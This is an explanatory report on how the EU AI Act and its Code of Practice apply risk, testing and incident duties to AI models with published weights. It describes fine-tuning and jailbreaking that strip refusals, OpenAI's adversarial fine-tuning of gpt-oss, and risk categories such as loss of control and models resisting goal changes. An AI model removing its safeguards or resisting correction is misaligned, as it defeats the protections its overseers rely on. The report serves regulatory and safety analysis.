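# EU risk-mitigation and incident duties for AI models whose weights are public

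## What are open weights, and which EU duties reach the most capable models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it covers AI systems in particular uses and products, while Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots, coding agents and other products. Providers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Some of these providers let anyone download their models. The duties still apply to them, even though they cannot take back, repair or monitor other people's copies.

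### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights then determine how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights. About 104 billion of them are used to process any one token (a word or part of a word), according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news desk. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot's help.

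The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples to shift its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Someone else might use examples of a model complying with dangerous requests, to weaken its tendency to refuse them. Both uses involve the same technique, which needs far less computing power than the original training.

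An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can reproduce or study the model. Few developers do this. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters less for safety duties than it might seem, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

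Anyone can download K3's weights, but not everyone can run the model. Holding it in memory at full precision takes more than seventy high-end graphics processors, by the Tencent desk's estimate. Compressed versions need less hardware, but models of this size will still mostly be run by cloud companies, well-funded firms and states, and by anyone who rents from them.

### What a provider controls before and after publication

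A provider that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Once the weights are public, requests no longer have to go through the provider. Moonshot unveiled its K3 model on 17 July 2026 and three days later stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). At that point Moonshot alone decided who could use K3. On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. By the next day, Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and other hosting companies had announced that they were offering K3, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026, *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？*).

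| Control | Weights private | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Provider admits users and can close accounts or block regions | Provider controls only its own service; others can copy the file and pass it on |
| Logs | Provider can see requests and answers | Provider can see traffic on its own service only |
| Filters | Provider can screen requests and answers outside the model | Other operators can leave the filters out |
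| Updates | One change reaches every user | A new version reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Shutdown | Switching off the servers ends all use | Provider can close its service and delete its repository page; existing copies keep running |

So the provider keeps control of its own repository page, its own hosted service, the text of the licence and the release of new versions. The page and the hosted service give it real control over part of the traffic, and for a popular app that part may be large. A licence is weaker because it has no technical effect on a copy, though it can forbid harmful uses and give the provider a legal claim against a violator it can identify. A new version helps if it is better than the old one, since most users will want it, but it won't stop someone who prefers the old version because of its flaws.

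Recital 112 of the AI Act warns that the necessary compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open-source release. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, quotes this recital in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, and concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before release. The same document acknowledges that others can more easily circumvent or remove mitigations once a model is open.

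### Which models fall under the strictest duties

The Act has two tiers of duties. All providers of general-purpose AI models have some documentation and copyright duties, and providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models from here on) have more. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. One of the Commission's examples is help with making biological weapons.

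A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include the number of users.

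A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow the provider to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk, because safeguards only count towards meeting the duties.

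The rules for counting computing power matter especially for open-weight models. Providers must count the computing power they spent generating private synthetic training data. If they distil a model, which means training it on the outputs of another "parent" model, they need not count the computing power used to train the parent. A developer could therefore produce a very capable model by distillation and stay under the 10^25 threshold. The Commission would then have to rely on evidence of the model's capabilities, or on designation.

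Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market. The guidelines give the example of a first upload to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer who uploads the model remains the provider, not the company that runs the repository. This applies even if the model is free, as long as it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Companies outside the EU, whether in Beijing or Seattle, are also covered if they make a model available in the EU.

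Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider who publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one who keeps them private.

### The four duties of Article 55(1)

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
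- (b) assess and mitigate EU-wide systemic risks and what gives rise to them, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- (c) keep track of, document and report, without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties apply however the provider releases the model. Duty (a) is the easiest to meet with open weights, since the provider can do most of the testing before release. Duty (b) is harder because it extends to use, and most use of a published model may happen on machines the provider doesn't know about. Duty (c) is harder for the same reason, since incidents may happen on those machines too. Under duty (d), protecting the weights from theft has little point once anyone can download them.

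Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and continues through its development, market availability and use. Providers must assess and mitigate risks "continuously" throughout, with no general exception for the period after the weights are published. The guidelines add that measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. An open-weight provider would presumably cite this wording to explain why it has stopped taking measures that it can no longer carry out.

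### How the Act, the guidelines and the Code fit together

Only the Act binds. The four duties take up a few lines of it, though, and two further documents fill them in.

In July 2025, the Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's scope: what counts as a model, who counts as a provider, and when modifying a model creates a new provider. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them is relying on a court to agree with it.

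The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what a provider should do. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into a set of commitments. Signatories write a risk-management framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, use criteria set in advance to decide whether those risks are acceptable, and put safety and security mitigations in place. They also report serious incidents and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for these models. The chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to complete the full cycle of assessment and mitigation at least once before putting a model on the market, which is the most important cycle for an open-weight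 provider.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Article 55 duties apply whether or not a company signs. If it does, the Commission concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the duties. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warn that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

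Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance either. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Code will therefore probably remain the main yardstick of compliance for some time.

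The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If they were right, the duties could extend to open-weight models well behind the frontier, for which the full set may be excessive.

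### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendment

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require mitigation, order a model's withdrawal or recall, and impose fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had begun by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

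Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were released in July 2024. Under the guidelines, providers do not have to retrain these older models where that is impossible or disproportionate. The grace period does not cover new models from the same companies.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million, so a young company that gives its best model away could face a maximum fine well above 3% of its turnover.

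In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms. An independent explainer, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, says it did not roll back any rules already in force, which would include the model duties. The Parliament's briefing, updated in October, still shows the 2025 and 2026 dates for general-purpose models. Its chart omits the 2027 deadline for older models, set by Article 111(3), so a provider relying on that date should check the amended text.

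### The open-weight frontier in late 2026

These duties matter for open weights because the leading open models are not far behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind.

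A lag of three to six months is in line with other estimates; Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the distance to the true frontier could be greater. Benchmark scores also provide little direct evidence of dangerous capabilities. Still, a capability that worries regulators in a closed model may well be available for download within about six months.

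K3 probably exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many it used, but the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as typical for a model with one billion weights trained on a large amount of data, which implies about 17 trillion tokens by the same rule. Training K3 on that many tokens would put it just over the threshold, before counting fine-tuning or private synthetic data. If Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from the same pre-training run, as the name suggests, the guidelines would treat the two as one model and add up their computing power.

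Amazon's Ergo is less certain to qualify. Raschka's model gallery lists it with 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active, so it would cross the compute threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens. Amazon could plausibly have trained it on that much data, given the company's resources, but this is a guess. Amazon could also argue that a model six months behind is not among the most advanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which 网易科技's *从DeepSeek、Kimi到“黄仁勋联盟”* (2026) reported as released on 13 August, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from the same month, are also candidates, but their training compute is hard to judge from outside.

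Of the two leaders, Amazon has signed the full Code, while Moonshot is not among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta are also absent from the list. Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are on it, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. If Amazon's Ergo is a systemic-risk model, the AI Office can check the company's conduct against each measure in the Code. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it has to work from Article 55 itself and whatever explanation Moonshot offers.

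Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the AI Office treats as systemic-risk models. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of them and keep it current, but the Commission does not appear to have published one yet.

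## How does the Code of Practice treat the decision to publish weights?

A signatory such as Amazon follows the same procedure to publish a model's weights as to launch the model through an API. The Code's Safety and Security chapter neither forbids open weights nor sets a separate procedure for them. The company must work out what could go wrong given how it plans to release the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote itself, and defend that decision to the AI Office. Because the assessment depends on the release plan, the risk from the same model can be acceptable if it is offered through an API but unacceptable if its weights are published.

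### Release among the sources of risk

Appendix 1.3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk, which might lead to such a risk alone or in combination. Fourteen are capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and ten are propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The other thirteen, in Appendix 1.3.3, mostly concern the model's setup and surroundings, and include "release and distribution strategies". That term covers offering a model through an API as well as publishing its weights, and the appendix does not rank the strategies.

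Some neighbouring entries matter more for open weights. The clearest is "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away, while most API users can only try to get around them with prompts. The number of end-users is another, although the hardware needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3 limits it. The list also includes the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A couple of entries favour publication. Theft of the weights is no longer a concern, and lack of transparency is arguably less of one because outside researchers can study the model directly.

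Appendix 1.2.2 lists characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic, including that the risk grows with the model's reach, that it can materialise faster than mitigations can respond, and that it is difficult or impossible to reverse. The last of these refers to harm that, once it has happened, is permanent or takes extraordinary effort to repair. An engineered pandemic would qualify whether its maker had used an API or a downloaded model. The list does not include the fact that nobody can take back published weights, which affects the decision to publish only at a later step, through the safety margin.

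For the gravest risks, these lists do not affect whether the company has to do an assessment. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that a signatory must identify for every systemic-risk model, however it releases the model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

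The lists of sources and characteristics help the company decide whether to add other risks to these four. One possible addition is sexual imagery of children. Filters on an API might keep that risk low, but it could be much higher once the weights are public and others can remove the safeguards. However, a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which would be hard to show because much smaller models can already produce such images.

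### From scenarios to a decision

After identifying the risks, the signatory writes scenarios that describe how each risk might come about (Measure 2.2). The signatory decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are appropriate. The release method affects this step most directly, because a scenario describes who does what with the model. The chapter's glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by other actors, so the signatory has to consider what strangers might do with downloaded copies. The signatory then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a range or a rating such as "moderate".

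Measure 4.1 requires the company to set criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, these must include tiers based on the model's capabilities, although the company may add other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so the model will usually fall into the same tier either way.

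Under Measure 1.1, a company's risk-management framework must describe the mitigations the company would need at each risk tier. If the framework requires the company to screen every request to a model in the second-highest tier, the company has in effect ruled out publishing the weights of any model in that tier, because other operators can run the model without the screen.

The company must also apply a safety margin, which has to allow for:

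- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out everything the model can do;
- mitigations that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

Publishing the weights makes the model's future capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards harder to bound, because other people can then improve the model and strip its safeguards without the company's involvement. The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but does not fix its size.

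If the risk is too high, the company adds mitigations and goes through the steps again. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's refusals), "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A refusal that withstands jailbreaking prompts but not a short fine-tuning run might be good enough behind an API that offers no fine-tuning, but it should count for very little if the company publishes the weights.

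Measure 4.2 allows the company to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". An API provider can still reduce risks after launch by tightening its filters or closing the service. A company that publishes weights has little chance to correct mistakes after release, since the measure's other options, to "withdraw, or recall" the model, do little about existing copies.

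Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in detail in the Model Report, including the safety margins, and to describe how it made the decision. The report must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is awkward for open weights. A company might write that its justification would fail if someone found an inexpensive way to remove the model's safeguards. That would be a sensible trigger for a review if the model were offered through an API, but a company that had published the weights could do little about it. If such a discovery is likely soon, Measure 4.2 already counts against publishing. A sound justification for publishing a dangerous model's weights therefore can't depend much on safeguards that others can remove.

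#### When the AI Office finds out

The Code does not require signatories to get the AI Office's approval before publishing weights. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office access within five business days of finalising it, so the Office should have the company's criteria about a week before launch. The Model Report is not due until launch, and can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report with the justification.

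This timing is tolerable for an API, because the AI Office can object in the first few weeks and still prevent most of the use. It works less well for published weights. Kimi K3 had spread to other hosts within a day, so an objection two weeks later would have come too late to prevent that.

The Code may require a second assessment when a signatory launches a model through its own service and later publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3. It requires an updated Model Report when a model's "affordances" change materially, and Appendix 1.3.3 groups release strategies with affordances. For a deliberate change to a model, the company must complete the full assessment before the change reaches the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as applying to major deployment decisions, and publishing the weights is surely one. A company could object that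 uploading the same weights does not change the model. On that narrower reading, it could pass the assessment for an API release and then publish the weights without any further assessment. The chapter's recitals call for an interpretation that serves its purpose, so the broader reading seems more plausible.

The company would also struggle to save work by treating its own API version as a "safe reference model". The Code allows this only if the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new release, and publishing the weights creates one because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

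### One model, released two ways

The following example shows how these steps can lead to different decisions for the same model. All the figures are invented, and a real framework would be more complicated.

A company wants to know how much its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it tests the model on a harmless stand-in task and scores its help from 0 to 100. The company's framework has three tiers: below 30, from 30 to 59, and 60 or more, where the company thinks serious help begins. With its safeguards on, the model refuses almost everything and scores 10. With them off, it scores 50, which puts its capabilities in the middle tier. Under the company's acceptance rule, the score with safeguards on plus the safety margin must stay below 60.

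For the API, the main scenario is that a user finds a prompt that gets past the refusals. If this happens twelve times a year and the company takes three days each time to notice and fix it, the model's dangerous help is available on 36 days a year, and only to people who know the prompt. For published weights, the main scenario is that someone fine-tunes the refusals away and uploads the result. If that happens ten days after publication, the altered model is available for the other 355 days of the first year and every year after. Other people may also train it on specialist data or connect it to better tools, and the company might never find out.

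| | API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score with safeguards on | 10 | 10 |
| Margin for safeguards failing | 15 | 40 |
| Margin for abilities the tests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Margin for later improvements | 5 | 10 |
| Total (must be below 60) | 35 | 65 |
| Decision | Release | Do not publish |

The biggest difference is in the second row. For published weights, the company assumes that someone will remove the safeguards completely, so it adds the full 40 points between the two scores. For the API, it adds 15 points, because each gap in the safeguards is brief and the company can close it. It also allows more for later improvements to published weights, since it can't control or retest what others build.

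For published weights, the total is the score without safeguards plus 15, so safeguards don't affect it. The company could therefore publish any model that scores below 45 without safeguards. It might get a model below 45 by, for example, removing some biology knowledge from the model itself.

The result depends heavily on judgement, though, because the Code sets neither the limit nor the margins. If the company put later improvements at 4 points instead of 10, the total would be 59 and it could publish the weights. A rival with a limit of 70 could publish them with the original margins. The AI Office could argue that a company's figures were not appropriate, but it would be disputing a forecast, possibly after the weights were public.

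### A factor, but not a presumption or a ban

The Code of Practice treats the release of weights as one risk factor among many. Appendix 1.3.3 lists it as such, and Measure 5.1 makes it relevant to the choice of mitigations, without fixing how much it should count. The Code does not presume that open release carries higher risk, nor does it forbid open release above some tier.

The chapter does not presume that open-weight models carry higher risk and leave their providers to rebut that finding, although it uses presumptions elsewhere. Measure 8.1, for example, presumes that a company has allocated responsibility for risk properly if it follows a particular structure. An open-weight provider could fairly say that the safety margin amounts to a presumption of higher risk for models whose safety depends on their safeguards, since the margin has to allow for people deactivating them, which is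 always possible with published weights. But if a model scores 5 on the test above even with its safeguards off, publishing the weights adds little to that risk, and the provider has no presumption to rebut.

Measure 4.2 forbids a company to proceed when the risks are unacceptable, whatever the release method, but the Code names no risk tier at which publishing weights becomes unacceptable. A company's own framework could still rule out publication. If models keep getting more capable and their safeguards stay easy to remove, they will probably reach a tier at which a sensible framework would let the company offer an API but not publish the weights. The company could change that rule, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

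Open-weight providers can also argue that their model adds little risk because a similar one is already available for download. The Code leaves some room for this argument, since it lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather information. The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models is narrower. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its provider must have completed the full assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Kimi K3 came out later and Moonshot has not signed the Code, so a signatory probably couldn't use K3 as a reference. The signatory could still make the argument in its own Model Report, but the Code does not settle how much it should count.

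### How the drafts changed

The drafters began with open questions about open weights, then wrote several special provisions, and dropped most of them before the final text.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) already listed release strategies and the "potential to remove guardrails" as sources of systemic risk. It also named "model distribution", alongside model capabilities, as a possible origin of a risk, a stronger statement about release than anything in the final chapter. Under its drafting principles, some measures might be more or less stringent for open-source models, but the drafters did not specify which. They asked the public how open-weight providers could monitor models they had already released, and what response to serious incidents would suit them.

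This draft also gave companies more freedom to decide whether to proceed. If a model met the company's own conditions for stopping, the company could set out in its framework how it might proceed anyway, for instance based on a cost-benefit analysis.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, dropped distribution as an origin of risk and added speed and irreversibility to the considerations for identifying systemic risks. The drafters no longer wrote that measures might be more or less stringent. Instead, they wrote that commitments might need adapting to the different tools that providers have when they freely release weights. Several provisions followed this idea:

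- Companies needed a process for taking a model out of deployment only "where not openly released".
- Large companies had a target of spending 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, while the target for providers that released only open-source models was zero.
- The examples of a staged release included a closed release before any open one.
- Companies that released a model only as open source had to enforce licence terms requiring licensees to evaluate the model within their own systems.

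The licensing provision would have been very hard to carry out because a company can check on a few business customers but has no practical way to make thousands of anonymous downloaders run a rigorous evaluation.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept the sentence about adapting commitments but dropped all the numerical targets, including the target of zero for open-source providers. Under its commitment on risk acceptance, a company would compare the risks with its criteria "to inform" the decision to proceed. The corresponding commitment in the final Code requires the company to base the decision on that comparison, which leaves less room to go ahead for other reasons.

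The final chapter no longer contains the sentence about adapting commitments, the rule about evaluation by licensees, or the exception for openly released models when a company takes a model out of deployment. It still lists waiting before publishing the weights as one example of a safety mitigation.

The safety margin also changed. The second draft required a "considerable" margin that reflected missed capabilities, later improvements and general uncertainty. The final chapter requires only an "appropriate" margin, but it adds the possibility that people will circumvent or deactivate the mitigations, which decides the outcome in the example above. The wording on guardrails also moved from the "potential" to remove them to "vulnerability" to their removal. Safeguards on published weights can always potentially be removed, but some are more vulnerable than others, so the new wording gives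 a company more reason to make its safeguards harder to remove, though the change may be only stylistic.

The loss of the cost-benefit analysis probably matters most to open-weight providers, because much of the case for publishing weights rests on benefits such as independent research and less dependence on a few suppliers. The second draft still encouraged companies to consider the benefits of deployment when justifying a decision. The final measures on acceptance and justification do not mention these benefits. A company could perhaps include them in its own criteria, but it would still have to show that those criteria keep the risks acceptable.

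### Hugging Face's objections

Hugging Face took part in drafting the Code and published its comments. Its business centers on sharing models, so it has an interest in keeping the rules for open developers light. It mainly objected to the choice of risks that companies would have to assess, and did not focus on release as a risk factor.

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that this list favoured remote and speculative dangers over likelier ones, such as failures of AI-written code in critical systems. It thought that only cyberattacks and discrimination rested on specific accounts of how the harm would occur. It noted that several large developers already focused on the other topics in their own safety policies. It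 argued that those developers could pay for in-house assessments, while small and open developers rely on shared methods, which are hard to build when scientists do not agree on what the risk is.

Three months later, the third draft's list had shrunk to four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. The drafters had removed discrimination, one of the two risks that Hugging Face considered well grounded. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyberattacks as a risk that developers could measure and mitigate. It said the other three presented open developers with "an impossible challenge", because no established method would let them prove they had done enough. Hugging Face asked the drafters to move at least these three to the list of optional risks until the next review, which it expected in two years. The final chapter kept all four compulsory.

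The objection has some merit. If there is no agreed way to measure manipulation, a large company can produce a long report that shows little, and a small one may not be able to afford a report. The final chapter partly addresses this by accepting qualitative estimates, letting smaller companies submit less detailed Model Reports, and allowing them to ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

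Waiting for scientific consensus suits open weights especially poorly, because if a risk turned out to be real two years later, companies that had not assessed it could not retrieve their models. In March 2025, Hugging Face relied on a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and it described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Those judgements are weak evidence about the much more capable models companies publish today.

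Hugging Face also disputed the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, because it saw small teams reaching state-of-the-art performance, often by building on other people's open models. For now, the costs fall largely on companies that can bear them, such as Amazon. A publicly funded research group that trained a model above the compute threshold might find it much harder to pay for assessing four risks.

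The company welcomed the third draft's greater transparency about release decisions and its avoidance of repeated assessments for derived models. It was disappointed that the same draft discouraged companies from sharing evaluations and related data, which the second draft had promoted. The final chapter has a recital in favour of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but no measure that requires it.

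## How is a model tested when anyone will be able to modify it?

The decision to publish weights depends heavily on test scores, which depend on the version of the model the company tests. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the finished model scored about 0% on long-form questions about creating biological threats. It refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI's researchers then trained it further to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

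Anyone who downloads a model can try to modify it. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM models' developer, Z.ai, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It points out that a single strong team can publish its altered version for ordinary users to download. Such versions already circulate, and *Guardrails Under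 Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found almost no guardrails left on altered open-weight models in a July 2026 pilot test.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can damage its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

### What the Code requires of the tests

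Appendix 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires "model elicitation", which means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning, more computing power while the model runs, and added tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the company's risk scenarios. They must also match the expected context of use, including the tools people already connect to similar models.

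How much testers must be able to get out of a model therefore depends on the misuse scenario. If a company is worried about novices misusing its API, its testers need to get at least as much out of the model as a novice could with prompts found online. Once the weights are public, the same novice can download a version that experts have modified, so the testers should match the experts. This isn't explicit in the appendix, but the requirement is hard to read any other way for open weights.

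Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test their safety mitigations, including under fine-tuning attacks. The more a company relies on these mitigations to judge its model acceptable, the more thorough the tests must be. An open-weight provider can rely on its model's refusals, but then has to show that they survive fine-tuning. Or it can assume that someone will remove the refusals and show that the model is acceptable without them, which leaves much less to test under Appendix 3.3. OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss.

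For risk assessment, the chapter's glossary generally defines "the model" as all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. A company therefore can't treat a version stripped of safeguards as somebody else's product. The glossary doesn't specify whether the definition covers versions that outsiders make after publication. This hardly matters for removed safeguards, because the company has to assess its own version without them anyway. To decide how far to test for skills that outsiders might add, the company has to rely on the elicitation rule. The Model Report must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

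The Code also requires that testers have adequate access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with enough staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for testing most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model.

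The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Since OpenAI has published its approach, a signatory that plans to publish weights but tests only with prompts would have trouble meeting that definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that assessing the worst case for open weights requires testing under malicious fine-tuning, and that researchers still don't know how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

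### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own best training methods. Further training brought the refusal rate close to 0% while keeping the model's general abilities. They then tried to maximize one version's ability in biology, giving it web access, and another version's ability at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and extra training was unlikely to change that.

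They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The relevant threshold was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and trailed it on the other internal tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, puts o3 ahead on the tacit-knowledge test, so the two were about level on it. No model reached the expert baselines for finding mistakes in lab procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with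 web access.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. On professional-level security puzzles, the modified model scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches.

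OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model was below High in both areas. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, and the researchers say their findings contributed to the decision.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little risk is fairly strong. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Outside reviewers also checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

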